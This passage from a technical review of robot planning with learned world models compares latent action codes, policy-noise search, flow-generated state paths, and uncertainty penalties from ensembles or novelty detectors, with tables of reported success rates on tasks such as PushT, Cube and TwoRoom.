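Couso Coddou and colleagues conclude that the action space alone decides whether the planner can reach goals beyond the nearest cell. That holds for their planner and protocol, but raw actions can do better under other conditions. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), who also supplied the AntMaze recordings, reached 18% at three cells with LeWorldModel and raw actions. Their planner used gradients and replanned every 10 steps in episodes of up to 350 steps, and their model also received the robot's joint positions and velocities. Skill-JEPA's protocol allows at most 128 steps and two plans at that distance. With codes, LeWorldModel reached 25% in the Skill-JEPA experiments, so the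 difference between the action spaces might be much smaller with frequent replanning. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, a hierarchy of three world models, each planning over a longer time scale than the one below, reached 73%.

The long plans may also have lowered success with raw actions on PushT. In Skill-JEPA's protocol, each plan covers the whole distance to the goal. Caselli and colleagues varied the plan length for LeWorldModel with raw actions, while the robot always replanned every 25 steps. For goals 75 steps away, success was 3.3% with 75-step plans and 18.0% with 25-step plans. For goals 50 steps away, it was 22.0% with 50-step plans and 52.7% with 25-step plans. In Skill-JEPA's experiments, LeWorldModel's success at 80 steps was 6% with raw actions and 33% with codes. Shorter plans would probably have narrowed this gap, unless they had helped codes just as much.

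On TwoRoom, a better score can make distant goals reachable with raw actions. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) found that LeWorldModel's latent distance to the goal levels off and then falls slightly as the agent gets farther away. A planner that looks 25 steps ahead therefore gets almost no guidance towards a goal 100 steps away. Without changing the model, Singh replaced this distance with a learned estimate of the number of steps to the goal, which raised the success rate from 26% to 98%. The result comes from one task and one training seed.

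This flaw in the score probably affects Skill-JEPA's comparison less, because both versions use the same score and a plan that covers the whole distance can end near the goal, where latent distance is still informative. But Singh's result shows that raw actions are not the only obstacle to reaching distant goals.

### What the ablations rule out

Skill-JEPA has an extra encoder and decoder, and their training also shapes the latent states. To find out whether these additions explain the gain, Couso Coddou and colleagues removed the KL term and the random draw of codes, which leaves an ordinary autoencoder. They tested it with LeWorldModel on the four standard tasks. Planning over its codes was about as good as planning over raw actions on Cube and clearly worse on the other three tasks.

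The extra networks alone are therefore not the cause. The smaller number of search variables is not the cause either, because these codes had as many dimensions as Skill-JEPA's.

CEM may instead have started with the wrong centre and spread for these codes. Couso Coddou and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the autoencoder's codes and started CEM from it. Success rose to about the level of raw actions on Cube and TwoRoom, but stayed below it on PushT and Reacher. The same correction made no difference with Skill-JEPA's codes. They conclude that the codes have to match the planner's Gaussian in each state, which fitting one Gaussian across all states can't ensure.

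A further test supports this conclusion. On PushT, with one seed, they withheld the current latent state from the encoder, the decoder or both:

| Networks that receive the state | 20 steps | 40 steps | 60 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | 96 | 85 | 59 | 30 |
| Decoder only | 91 | 63 | 29 | 8 |
| Encoder only | 93 | 52 | 18 | 8 |
| Neither | 91 | 60 | 20 | 8 |

With raw actions and one seed, the success rates were 94%, 63%, 31% and 8%. Codes that don't depend on the state in both networks were therefore no better than raw actions. If the encoder doesn't receive the state, each chunk has the same code in every state, and the chunks that occur in one state may fill only a small part of the Gaussian.

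The plain autoencoder's codes may have failed because it was trained without noise, rather than because they didn't match the planner's first candidates. In the version with the KL term, training adds noise to each code, so the predictor and decoder are also trained on nearby codes. Without this noise, the networks may have given erratic outputs between training points, which would happen with any planner that samples there. Couso Coddou and colleagues did not test noise without the KL term, so they cannot rule this out. They also did not measure the mismatch in individual states, so their evidence for state-by-state matching is indirect.

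Results from Caselli and colleagues' planner are independent evidence that learned codes alone don't help. They trained their codes without a KL term. On PushT with goals 50 steps away, their unrestricted search over these codes did worse than planning over raw actions with the same base model, which reached 52.7%.

But a Gaussian fitted to pooled codes can be good enough in other designs. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) starts its search from such a Gaussian and also clips each number in a code to the middle 96% of its recorded values. Zhang and colleagues do the same in H-JEPA, which did well on AntMaze. Their codes have only four numbers and are used to choose subgoals, while a separate planner searches for the raw actions. A poor code may do less harm in that role, since the robot never executes it directly.

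### Moving the Gaussian instead

The opposite approach keeps raw actions and moves the planner's Gaussian. In *PRISM* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a small network takes the current latent state and the goal's latent state and predicts a mean $\mu_p$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_p$ for each number in the plan. The planner multiplies this Gaussian by its own standard one. The result is again a Gaussian, with

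$$
\sigma^2=\frac{1}{1+1/\sigma_p^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\,\frac{\mu_p}{\sigma_p^2}.
$$

If the network predicts a command of 2 with standard deviation 0.5, the planner samples around 1.6 with standard deviation 0.45. If the prediction is less certain, say 2 with standard deviation 3, the planner samples around 0.2 with standard deviation 0.95, almost as it would without the prediction.

Wang and colleagues tested this with LeWorldModel on the four standard tasks, with goals 25 steps away and ten evaluation seeds. PRISM's success rate was 11.8 to 35.4 points higher than that of MPPI from a standard Gaussian, depending on the task and the number of candidates. PRISM with 32 candidates per round also did better on every task than ordinary MPPI with 128.

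The gain on Reacher shows that a better starting distribution can help even there. However, PRISM's Gaussian depends on the goal as well as the state, so it already contains part of the solution. Executing its mean without search succeeded in 7% of episodes on Reacher and 76% on TwoRoom. Skill-JEPA's prior contains no information about the goal. Couso Coddou and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, so it is unclear whether codes have an advantage over a Gaussian that adapts to the state.

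### Prediction errors on the planner's candidates

Couso Coddou and colleagues compared LeWorldModel's predicted latent states with the real ones for up to 80 steps. On recorded action chunks, the versions with raw actions, plain autoencoder codes and Skill-JEPA codes had similar errors, and Skill-JEPA's was sometimes the highest, which suggests that its model isn't simply more accurate. On the planner's first candidates, the errors of the other two versions were several times larger than on the recordings. Skill-JEPA's error increased less and was the lowest on all tasks, except on PushT beyond 40 steps.

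This agrees with the proposed explanation, but the measure may exaggerate the difference because it divides each error by the error of predicting no change. Random raw commands partly cancel out, so the robot may hardly move. The divisor is then small, and even a modest error gives a large ratio.

The gain on PushT is harder to explain. Codes raised LeWorldModel's success there from 24% to 59% at 60 steps and from 6% to 33% at 80, even though predictions at those distances were no more accurate. Total error may be the wrong measure of how well a model ranks candidates. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the error into a part that all candidates from a given state share and a part that differs between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differs led to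 a better choice of candidates than correcting only the shared part, although it left more total error. Codes could therefore improve the ranking on PushT without lowering the total error, but nobody has measured this for Skill-JEPA.

Couso Coddou and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that codes focus the search on behaviour from the recordings. If an agent moves one unit per command on average, 80 independent random commands will typically take it about $\sqrt{80} \approx 9$ units in a given direction. If each code instead decodes to four equal commands, 20 random codes will take it about $4\sqrt{20} \approx 18$ units. The first candidates then reach twice as far with codes, however accurate the model is.

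The result on Cube also fits this explanation. Min and colleagues scored candidates from LeWorldModel's own raw-action search by their latent distance to the goal. On Cube, this score barely correlated with the real distance, even when they replaced the predicted final states with the real ones. More accurate predictions would therefore hardly have improved the choice among those candidates, yet codes raised LeWorldModel's success on Cube from 47% to 82% at 80 steps. The codes may have produced better candidates. The score could still have been useful earlier in the search, when the candidates differed more.

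Running both searches with the simulator instead of the world model would help show whether any gain comes from an easier search or from more reliable predictions. Couso Coddou and colleagues don't report this test.

### Four planners, and a case where refinement hurts

If the benefit comes from the starting distribution, it should not depend on how a planner refines its candidates. Couso Coddou and colleagues repeated the comparison for LeWorldModel with three more planners. iCEM is a variant of CEM that correlates its random draws over time and carries some elites into the next round. Their version of MPPI keeps the spread of its samples fixed, and Predictive Sampling is another name for random shooting. Each planner scored 9,000 candidates per plan.

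| Planner | Gain from codes, in points | TwoRoom at 80 steps: raw actions | TwoRoom at 80 steps: codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 17.5 | 32 | 69 |
| iCEM | 29.8 | 17 | 50 |
| MPPI | 28.1 | 20 | 81 |
| Predictive Sampling | 20.8 | 44 | 94 |

The gains are averages over the four standard tasks and the four distances. On average, codes helped with every planner, and on Reacher they helped with all but CEM. The gains with iCEM and MPPI are large partly because these planners did so badly with raw actions.

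Predictive Sampling tests the starting distribution most directly because it runs only one round. When planning over codes, it beat 30 rounds of CEM over raw actions in 13 of 16 combinations of task and distance.

Refinement did not reliably improve plans over codes. Averaged over all tasks and distances, CEM, which refines its candidates over several rounds, and Predictive Sampling, which uses a single round, both succeeded in about 78% of episodes. At 80 steps, CEM did better than Predictive Sampling on PushT (33% against 22%) but worse on TwoRoom (69% against 94%). Both planners used the same trained models and the same number of candidates, so the extra rounds made the plans on TwoRoom worse.

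Couso Coddou and colleagues did not establish why refinement hurt planning over codes. CEM may have moved away from the standard Gaussian towards codes that the model overrates, much as the gradient search of Liu and colleagues moved towards overrated actions. CEM also executes the mean of its elites, and in TwoRoom the mean of several good routes may miss the door, as in Jia and colleagues' Wall task. The problem is not specific to codes, because refinement also hurt raw actions on TwoRoom, where CEM reached 32% and Predictive Sampling 44%.

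## Staying near the data while the search narrows

A planner that starts with likely codes may end with unlikely ones, because each round of CEM moves the Gaussian towards the best-scoring candidates, whether or not the new codes are likely under the prior. This may be why 30 rounds of refinement did worse than a single round in the two-room experiments of Couso Coddou and colleagues. In October 2026, Hegde and colleagues at NVIDIA proposed correcting this by rescaling every new code to the length that codes typically had in training.

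### Searching over a policy's noise

The codes here are the random input of a flow-matching policy, a network that imitates recorded behaviour by turning noise into actions. Training takes a recorded action chunk $a$ and a vector $\epsilon$ of standard Gaussian noise with as many numbers, and mixes them in a random proportion $\sigma$ between 0 and 1:

$$a_\sigma=(1-\sigma)\,a+\sigma\,\epsilon .$$

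The network learns to predict $\epsilon-a$, the direction from the actions to the noise, given this mixture, $\sigma$, and the latent states of recent camera images. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and moves against the predicted direction in eight equal steps. These steps add no randomness, so in a given state the same noise vector always yields the same chunk.

On most of the robot-arm tasks, a chunk consists of five commands with seven numbers each, so the chunk and its noise vector each have 35 numbers. A plan of five chunks has 175 numbers whether the search is over noise or raw actions, so any benefit of searching over noise can't come from having fewer variables.

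The same network also predicts the next latent state from a chunk. With CEM, each decision goes as follows:

1. Draw 64 plans from a Gaussian over noise, which starts as the standard Gaussian.
2. Rescale each of the five noise vectors in a plan to length $\sqrt{35}$.
3. Decode the first vector in the current latent state and predict where the resulting chunk leads. Decode the second vector in that imagined state, and continue to the fifth.
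4. Score each plan by the distance between its last predicted latent state and the goal.
5. Refit the Gaussian to the best eight plans and repeat, for three rounds in total.
6. Execute the first chunk of the best plan, then plan again.

The first round amounts to drawing 64 plans from the policy and ranking them. In later rounds, changing the first noise vector also changes the later chunks, because the policy decodes them in a different imagined state.

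### Why noise has a typical length

The squared length of a Gaussian noise vector is the sum of its squared entries, each of which averages 1. With 35 entries, the sum averages 35 with a standard deviation of about 8.4, so the length is usually close to $\sqrt{35}\approx 5.9$. Nearly all draws therefore lie close to a sphere of that radius, and only about two in a million are less than half that long. The origin has the highest probability density, but so little volume surrounds it that almost no draws land there.

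This shell gets thinner, relative to its radius, as the number of dimensions grows. *LoRN* (Liu, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length varies by about 13% for a small policy with 28 noise numbers and by 0.1% for a model with 506,880. Some of the earlier methods limit each number in a code to a fixed range, which therefore still allows codes from a central region where the decoder has had almost no training.

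Short noise vectors tend to produce actions close to the average. If the recorded values of a command follow a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, an ideal flow-matching policy turns noise $\epsilon$ into $m+\tau\epsilon$. Halving the noise halves the distance from the average command, and zero noise gives the average. Hegde and colleagues compare this to sampling at a lower temperature, which favours the most common behaviour. Like averaging the recordings, shrinking the noise can help when the behaviour varies around one good movement, but it can steer a vehicle into the tree when half the recordings pass on each side.

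Hegde and colleagues argue that as a planner's search narrows, its proposals drift towards such short vectors. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a short one. For example, the average of eight independent draws typically has length $\sqrt{35/8}\approx 2.1$. If the planner then samples around this average with a spread of 0.5, the new vectors have a typical length of only 3.6.

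CEM does not shrink its proposals automatically, however. It refits both the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma_j$ in each dimension to the $K$ elites, and for these

$$\|\mu\|^2+\sum_j\sigma_j^2=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|\epsilon_k\|^2 .$$

The left side is the average squared length of the next draws, and the right side is the same average for the elites. Drift therefore occurs only if the score favours short vectors, the planner reduces its spread faster than plain CEM does, or the planner executes the average itself. MPPI, which Hegde and colleagues also tested, executes a weighted average. They did not report the lengths of the proposals, so the size of the drift is unknown.

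### What rescaling restores and gives up

Rescaling, which Hegde and colleagues call projection, replaces each proposal $\epsilon$ with $\sqrt{A}\,\epsilon/\|\epsilon\|$, where $A$ is the number of dimensions, so the planner searches only over directions. The decoder is invertible and could otherwise produce any action, but with the length fixed it can produce only a small subset of them. In the Gaussian example, with the same $\tau$ for all 35 numbers, every chunk it can produce lies at a distance of $\tau\sqrt{35}$ from the average chunk. This rules out violent commands far from the average, but it also rules out the average chunk and everything near it, so the planner can no longer choose a more typical action by shortening the noise.

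How much the noise's length matters depends on the policy. Liu, Anwar and colleagues multiplied the noise of several trained policies by a constant and measured their success. One large model, Cosmos3-Edge, failed when the length was more than 5% off. Another, DreamZero-14B, worked at lengths from 0.1 to 1.2 times normal but failed at 1.5 times.

Noise can have the right length and still be atypical. A vector with 5.9 in one place and zeros elsewhere lies on the sphere, but training would almost never produce it. Liu, Anwar and colleagues tested a milder case with $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy that succeeded in 71% of episodes on a cube-transfer task with ordinary noise. Success was 69% when an untrained network supplied noise of normal length in varied patterns, but fell to 24% when the noise repeated the same few numbers at every step of the chunk. *StressDream* (2026), which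 optimises the noise of video models, therefore constrains the noise's length, how evenly it is spread and whether it contains regular patterns.

Rescaling doesn't prevent model exploitation either. Every direction on the sphere is equally probable under the prior, so a planner can still pick the one whose outcome the model most overrates. In *Dream to Remember*, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026) train a small network inside a world model to choose a policy's noise, and warn that the network can exploit prediction errors. They add a penalty that keeps the decoded actions close to those from ordinary noise. Work on image generators also suggests that constraining the noise is a weaker safeguard than constraining the output. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) penalises improbable noise to stop a search from finding unnatural images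 with high scores, but *MIRA* (2025) argues that this is insufficient because nearby noise vectors can produce dissimilar images.

### Results with about 200 demonstrations

Hegde and colleagues tested their planner on PushT, using 206 human demonstrations, and on five simulated robot-arm tasks, using 200 demonstrations per task. They added moving distractors to the images, trained every model with five seeds, and ran 50 episodes per seed.

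Planning over raw actions succeeded in only 3% to 8% of episodes on average, whichever world model and planner they used. Planning over noise did better than the policy alone on average. For three of the tasks they list exact success rates in percent, with CEM as the planner:

| Task | Policy without planning | Noise planning, rescaled | Noise planning, not rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 94.0 | 97.6 | 93.0 |
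| Can | 82.8 | 78.8 | 23.0 |
| Square | 80.4 | 87.2 | 75.0 |

Without rescaling, planning was no better than the policy on any of the three tasks, and on Can it was far worse. Rescaling clearly matters, although the reason for the drift is uncertain. With rescaling, planning beat the policy by about 7 points on Square and 4 on Lift. On Can it scored 4 points lower than the policy, which is within the variation between training seeds. The average gain over the three tasks was 2 points.

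The planner also received a goal, which the policy did not. This goal was the latent state 25 steps after the demonstration frame most similar to the current one. Some of the gain may come from the goal rather than the search.

Most of the success comes from the policy. Hegde and colleagues tried leaving out policy training and searching over the noise of a decoder that had learned only to infer the action between two known states. Success fell to 0.8% on Lift and zero on Can and Square. When they instead left out the separate training for forward prediction, planning stayed within 4 points of the same model's policy on every task, though policy training also involves some prediction of future states.

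This makes the failure with raw actions harder to interpret. Hegde and colleagues take it as confirmation that the planner exploits errors in the dynamics model. But the raw-action planner scored only 192 plans per decision, starting from uncoordinated noise, so it may never have tried a good plan. LeWorldModel's usual planner scores at least 3,000. The noise planner could have ignored the model's scores and still succeeded about as often as the policy. Hegde and colleagues did not report a comparison of predicted with real outcomes, which would separate the two explanations.

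### Starting from the policy, then changing the actions

Hegde and colleagues call their system LeWAM. So do Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, whose planner also starts with samples from a flow-matching policy but then refines the raw actions. Their policy receives the goal image and the number of steps left, so its samples already head for the goal. The planner draws a chunk, predicts the next latent state, draws another chunk there, and continues until it has a full plan. It then adjusts the actions in each plan $A$ by gradient descent on

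$$\mathcal C(A)+0.01\,\|A-A_{\text{sample}}\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal C$ is the predicted distance to the goal and $A_{\text{sample}}$ is the plan that the policy proposed.

The second term discourages large changes, and after each update the planner clips every normalised command to between −3 and 3. But the final choice among plans uses only $\mathcal C$, so it doesn't penalise a plan for having moved away from its sample. Clipping also can't exclude unfamiliar combinations of commands. The strongest safeguard is probably the short search, since five updates with a step size of 0.05 can move each command by only about 0.25. The policy doesn't revise its later chunks when the refinement changes the earlier ones, so the later chunks may no longer suit the state in which the robot would execute them, though replanning after five steps limits the damage.

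With goals 25 steps away, adding planning to the policy raised the success rate from 85.3% to 98.7% on Push-T and from 88.0% to 93.3% on Scene, where an arm handles several objects. It made almost no difference on a button puzzle (73.3% to 74.0%), and on Cube the policy alone already succeeded every time. These gains reflect the combined effect of choosing among samples and refining with gradients. On Push-T, updates after the fifth brought no improvement.

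Searching over raw actions still worked in this system. When Fu and colleagues removed the policy and ran ordinary CEM with the same dynamics model, it succeeded in 84% of episodes on Push-T and 86% on Cube. They had 18,685 recordings for Push-T, about 90 times as many as Hegde and colleagues, and many were not expert demonstrations, so the model had probably learned the results of a wider range of actions. On ToolHang, with only 200 human demonstrations, LeWorldModel with raw-action CEM reached 35.4%, not far above the 22.7% for doing nothing, while the planner that started from policy samples reached 94.7%. The two methods also used different world models, but the result is consistent with raw-action search performing worst when data are scarce.

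*FlowMPC* (Hamel, 2026) also refines policy samples as raw actions, using MPPI. Only 24 of the 512 initial candidates come from the policy, and the rest are random. Even so, the success rate rose from 93.1% to 97.4% on one object-picking task and from 56.8% to 66.4% on a harder one. The planner looked only one step ahead on the first task and three on the second, and the world model kept learning from new experience, as PlaNet's did.

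### Generating the states first

*LeFlow* (Huang, Shangguan and colleagues, 2026) plans without any refinement. It uses a frozen LeWorldModel and trains a flow model to generate paths of latent states from the current image to the goal image. The flow model keeps the two ends of the path fixed and fills in the four states between them. A separate inverse dynamics decoder then infers the five raw actions that lead from each state to the next.

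A generated path may contain a step that no action can produce. The decoder still returns an action for that step, but the action won't keep the robot on the path. LeFlow therefore runs the decoded actions through LeWorldModel and ranks the plans by where the model predicts they will end, not by where the generated paths end. It ranks 64 plans in a single round and executes the best one.

Drift can't occur, because the planner doesn't use the scores from one batch to generate another. The planner can still choose the most overrated of the 64 candidates, and the decoder can still extrapolate when a path contains an unfamiliar transition. A training term that rewards paths consistent with LeWorldModel's predictions is meant to reduce such transitions, but removing it made no difference on PushT and lowered performance on Reacher by 2 points.

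LeFlow succeeded in 95.2% of episodes on PushT and 86.8% on Reacher, compared with 89.3% and 68.0% for CEM over raw actions with the same world model. It also reached 100% on both TwoRoom and Cube, where CEM reached 82.0% and 73.3%. LeFlow ran 4 to 14 times faster. The Cube scores need some caution because Fu and colleagues found that a robot that does nothing passes the usual test in 42.7% of episodes with goals 25 steps away, since the cube is already close enough to its target. They also require the gripper to reach its position in the goal image, which lowers this figure to 2.7%.

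The improvement may not come from generating states instead of actions. Huang and colleagues also trained a flow model to generate action chunks directly and ranked its plans the same way. It reached 93.5% on PushT and 83.0% on Reacher, compared with 96.5% and 87.5% for LeFlow in the same test. With 200 episodes each, these differences could be due to chance. Ranking mattered more on Reacher, where executing the first generated plan without ranking lowered success to 77.0%.

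The approach depends heavily on how much data the generator is trained on. With DINO-WM as the world model on PushT, success rose from 38% to 78% as the generator's training set grew from 1,000 to 15,000 recordings. Ranking 512 plans instead of 64 raised success to 86%, about the same as the 84% for CEM with 9,000 candidates. In this test, choosing from more generated plans evidently did not lead the planner to worse ones.

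Distant goals remain a problem even without drift. When Huang and colleagues retrained LeFlow on PushT to generate paths of 10 chunks instead of 5, success fell from 94% to 32%, and with 20 chunks it fell to 6%. Longer paths are harder to generate, and the model's prediction errors build up over more steps before the ranking. Success declined less steeply for Fu and colleagues' planner, which can adjust its samples. On its version of the task, success fell from 94.7% for goals 25 steps away to 43.3% at 100 steps.

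## Keeping raw actions: penalties, broader data and retrained models

A planner that searches over codes loses good movements that the recordings don't contain, and it needs a decoder trained to work in every state the robot may reach. The alternatives let the planner choose any raw action and deal with the model's errors by lowering the scores of doubtful plans, retraining the model, or collecting data so broad that few actions are unfamiliar. Given its drawbacks, a latent action space is worth using only if it adds something to these methods.

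### What an ideal penalty would do

A penalty adds an amount $U(u)$ to the predicted cost of each plan $u$, and this amount should be large when the prediction is unreliable. Suppose it always covers the model's error, so that $|\hat D(u) - D(u)| \le U(u)$ for every plan, where $D$ is the true cost and $\hat D$ the predicted one. The planner executes $\hat u$, the plan with the lowest sum of predicted cost and penalty. For any other plan $u$,

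$$D(\hat u)\;\le\;\hat D(\hat u)+U(\hat u)\;\le\;\hat D(u)+U(u)\;\le\;D(u)+2U(u).$$

The proof follows the same steps as the one by You and colleagues, with the penalty in place of the largest gap. The chosen plan is therefore almost as good as any plan that the model predicts reliably. Without a penalty, a single badly overrated plan invalidates this guarantee.

In the earlier example, plans A and B resembled recorded gaits, C was a violent jerk, and E was an efficient movement that no recording contained. If each penalty equals the gap between predicted and true cost, the penalised costs are 1.2 for A, 2.0 for B, 8.0 for C and 1.6 for E. The planner picks A, as it did when restricted to likely codes. But if a better model predicted a cost of 0.5 for E, with a gap of 0.3, E's penalised cost would fall to 0.8 and the planner would switch to it, while the restricted planner would still pick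 A.

An ideal penalty would make codes unnecessary as a defence against model errors, though codes might still make the search easier. But nobody knows the model's error on a plan until the robot has executed it.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

The usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of networks that learn from the same recordings but start from different random weights. Training makes their predictions similar for familiar actions but not for actions far from the data, so a large disagreement suggests that the networks are extrapolating.

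Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, made such penalties popular. Both train a policy inside the learned model, but a planner can use the same penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form, in which an uncertainty $u(s,a)$ with weight $\lambda$ lowers the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

MOReL measures uncertainty as the largest difference between any two networks' predictions, according to *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In MOPO, each network predicts a Gaussian over next states, and the measure is the largest spread among them. In *MOPO*'s experiments (2020), spread and disagreement between networks worked about equally well on standard benchmarks, but spread worked better on tasks that required unfamiliar behaviour. Both worked much better than no penalty.

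The weight $\lambda$ matters a lot. The next table gives each of the four plans a made-up disagreement and shows the penalised cost for three values of $\lambda$.

| Plan | True cost | Predicted cost | Disagreement | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.2$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.0 |
| C | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.90 | 1.30 | 4.5 |
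| E | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.9 |

The planner still picks the jerk with the smallest weight and falls back on a recorded gait with the largest. With $\lambda = 0.2$ it picks E, the best plan, which a decoder trained on these recordings would exclude. The best argument for penalties is that they can separate an unfamiliar plan that the model predicts fairly well from one that it predicts badly, whereas a likelihood criterion treats both as unfamiliar.

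*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the trade-off in an experiment with a model of the ANYmal D quadruped. A policy trained without a penalty earned more reward in the model but visited more uncertain states. Stronger penalties lowered the reward in the model but brought it closer to the reward in simulation.

An ensemble can help even without a penalty, because averaging several estimates cancels part of their independent errors. If five networks had fully independent errors, averaging would shrink the standard deviation of the error, and with it the planner's typical overestimate, by a factor of $\sqrt5\approx 2.2$. In *EfficientTDMPC* (2026), plans chosen with a single return estimate received very high scores from that same estimate, while the scores of plans chosen with the ensemble average agreed better with the simulator. On four humanoid tasks,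 the paper used a disagreement penalty when computing training targets from stored experience, and also applying it during action selection brought no further improvement.

### Networks that agree on a mistake

Disagreement can be small when the error is large. Let $f_1,\dots,f_N$ be the networks' predictions of some quantity, $\bar f$ their average and $y$ the true value. Then

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (f_i-y)^2=\underbrace{(\bar f-y)^2}_{\text{shared error}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} .$$

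A disagreement penalty depends only on the second term. If all the networks predict a cost of 0.5 for plan C and are wrong by 7.5, their disagreement is zero, so no value of $\lambda$ will stop the planner from choosing C.

The networks are likely to share errors because they have the same recordings, architecture and training method. For example, if the cube comes up with the gripper in every recording where the gripper closes near it, all the networks may learn that closing the gripper near a cube lifts it, and may predict a successful grasp even when the gripper narrowly misses. The search makes this worse because the plan with the lowest penalised cost tends to be one for which the networks' predictions are too optimistic and agree with each other.

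*Revisiting Design Choices* points out that neural networks are hard to calibrate even on familiar data, and that a penalty has to be calibrated for the unfamiliar states a new policy visits. It also mentions work that did better by ignoring model uncertainty and using conservative estimates of future reward instead.

A penalty can also steer a robot towards danger. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, simulated a robot that had to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. With the model and planner unchanged, the robot collided in 26% of episodes without a penalty, 30% with a penalty weight of 1 and 34% with a weight of 5. The correlation between disagreement and closeness to a collision was only about 0.1. Wang attributes the extra collisions to the penalty favouring predictable routes, which can run close to obstacles in narrow corridors.

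However, the planner's cost contained only the distance to the goal, so it would not have directly penalized collisions even with a perfect model. When Wang added a term for the predicted distance to the nearest obstacle, collisions fell to 1%. The experiment mainly shows that penalizing uncertainty about the next state is a poor substitute for a cost term that the task needs. It provides less evidence about exploitation. Wang expects disagreement penalties to work better when the robot can observe everything and the dynamics are smooth.

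### Discarding uncertain plans

A planner can also set a limit on disagreement instead of penalizing it. Zhan, Zhu and Xu proposed this in *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (2021). Their planner, MOPP, samples raw actions from a policy that imitates the recordings, but with a wider spread than the policy's own. At each step, it keeps the sampled action with the highest estimated future reward. It then discards every plan in which two networks disagree by more than a threshold at any step. If fewer than a fifth of the plans remain, it adds back the least uncertain of the discarded plans until it has a fifth. The final actions are a weighted average of the remaining plans, as in MPPI.

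Zhan and colleagues sample widely because, they argue, a dynamics model may generalise well to rare actions if the dynamics there are simple, and a planner confined to imitation can't benefit from this. TAP's threshold on plan probability has a similar form, but it discards rare plans even when their outcomes are easy to predict.

The table compares MOPP with MOPO and with MBOP, an earlier planner that samples close to an imitation policy. The scores are averages over three walking and running robots or, for the robot hand, over twelve tasks.

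| Recordings | MOPP | MBOP | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 9.8 | 8.4 | 20.2 |
| Mediocre policy | 52.4 | 44.8 | 29.4 |
| Mixed, from many stages of training | 31.3 | 21.5 | 53.2 |
| Mediocre and expert | 98.2 | 77.1 | 43.9 |
| Robot hand | 54.5 | 41.2 | 0.8 |

MOPO did better than MOPP on varied recordings and much worse on narrow ones. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the dynamics model, which learns poorly from narrow data. MOPP's imitation policy keeps its candidates reasonable even then.

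On the same twelve hand tasks, TAP, which searches over codes, averaged 51.9, and LatentDiffuser averaged 54.6. A planner over 24-dimensional raw actions therefore did about as well as two planners over latent actions. The three systems have different models, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a high-dimensional action space doesn't by itself require codes. The planner may instead need a source of coordinated candidates, which an imitation policy can supply without compressing the actions.

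Pruning only works if enough of the candidate plans are good. On a walker task, Zhan and colleagues found that a wider spread of candidates improved the score up to a point. Beyond that, most plans were unreliable, and pruning kept bad ones because it always keeps at least a fifth of the candidates. The threshold also needed tuning, since 0.1 was too strict, 10 was too lenient, and 2 gave the best results.

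### Penalising unfamiliar states

An ensemble isn't the only way to detect extrapolation. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained a variational autoencoder on the latent states of DINO-WM. Such a network reconstructs states like those in its training data well and other states badly, so its reconstruction error can serve as a measure of novelty. CEM searches over raw actions as usual, but the cost of a plan is now

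$$\|\hat z_{T+1}-z_{\text{goal}}\|^2+w\sum_{t=2}^{T+1}\|\hat z_t-\mathrm{VAE}(\hat z_t)\|^2 ,$$

with both distances averaged over the numbers in the latent state. The sum covers every predicted state, so a plan can't pass through strange states on the way to a good final one. Here the autoencoder only judges plans, whereas in latent-action planning it generates them.

Jing and Boularias tested this in simulation, with a robot arm that pushes small particles, pushes a rope or folds a cloth. They kept the training sets small, with 100 recordings for the particles and the cloth and 1,000 for the rope, all from random actions. The results are distances between the final and desired shapes, so lower is better.

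| Task | $w=0$ (plain DINO-WM) | $w=0.125$ | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.375$ | $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The headline improvements are 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. These figures are probably too high, because each average covers only five scenes and the weight for each task was chosen for its results on apparently the same scenes. The best of four noisy results tends to overstate the true improvement, for the same reason that a planner's chosen plan tends to do worse than predicted. The cloth results also rise and fall as the weight grows, which suggests a lot of noise. Still, every weight above zero improved on plain DINO-WM for the rope and the cloth.

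The method can't detect a wrong prediction that looks familiar. If the model predicts that a cube sticks to a gripper that missed it, the predicted state resembles many recorded states of successful grasps, so the autoencoder will reconstruct it well. A decoder for actions has a related weakness, since the model can also mispredict the outcome of a familiar action. Jing and Boularias also acknowledge that the penalty discourages unfamiliar states even when the model predicts them correctly.

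### Checking the final state in two ways

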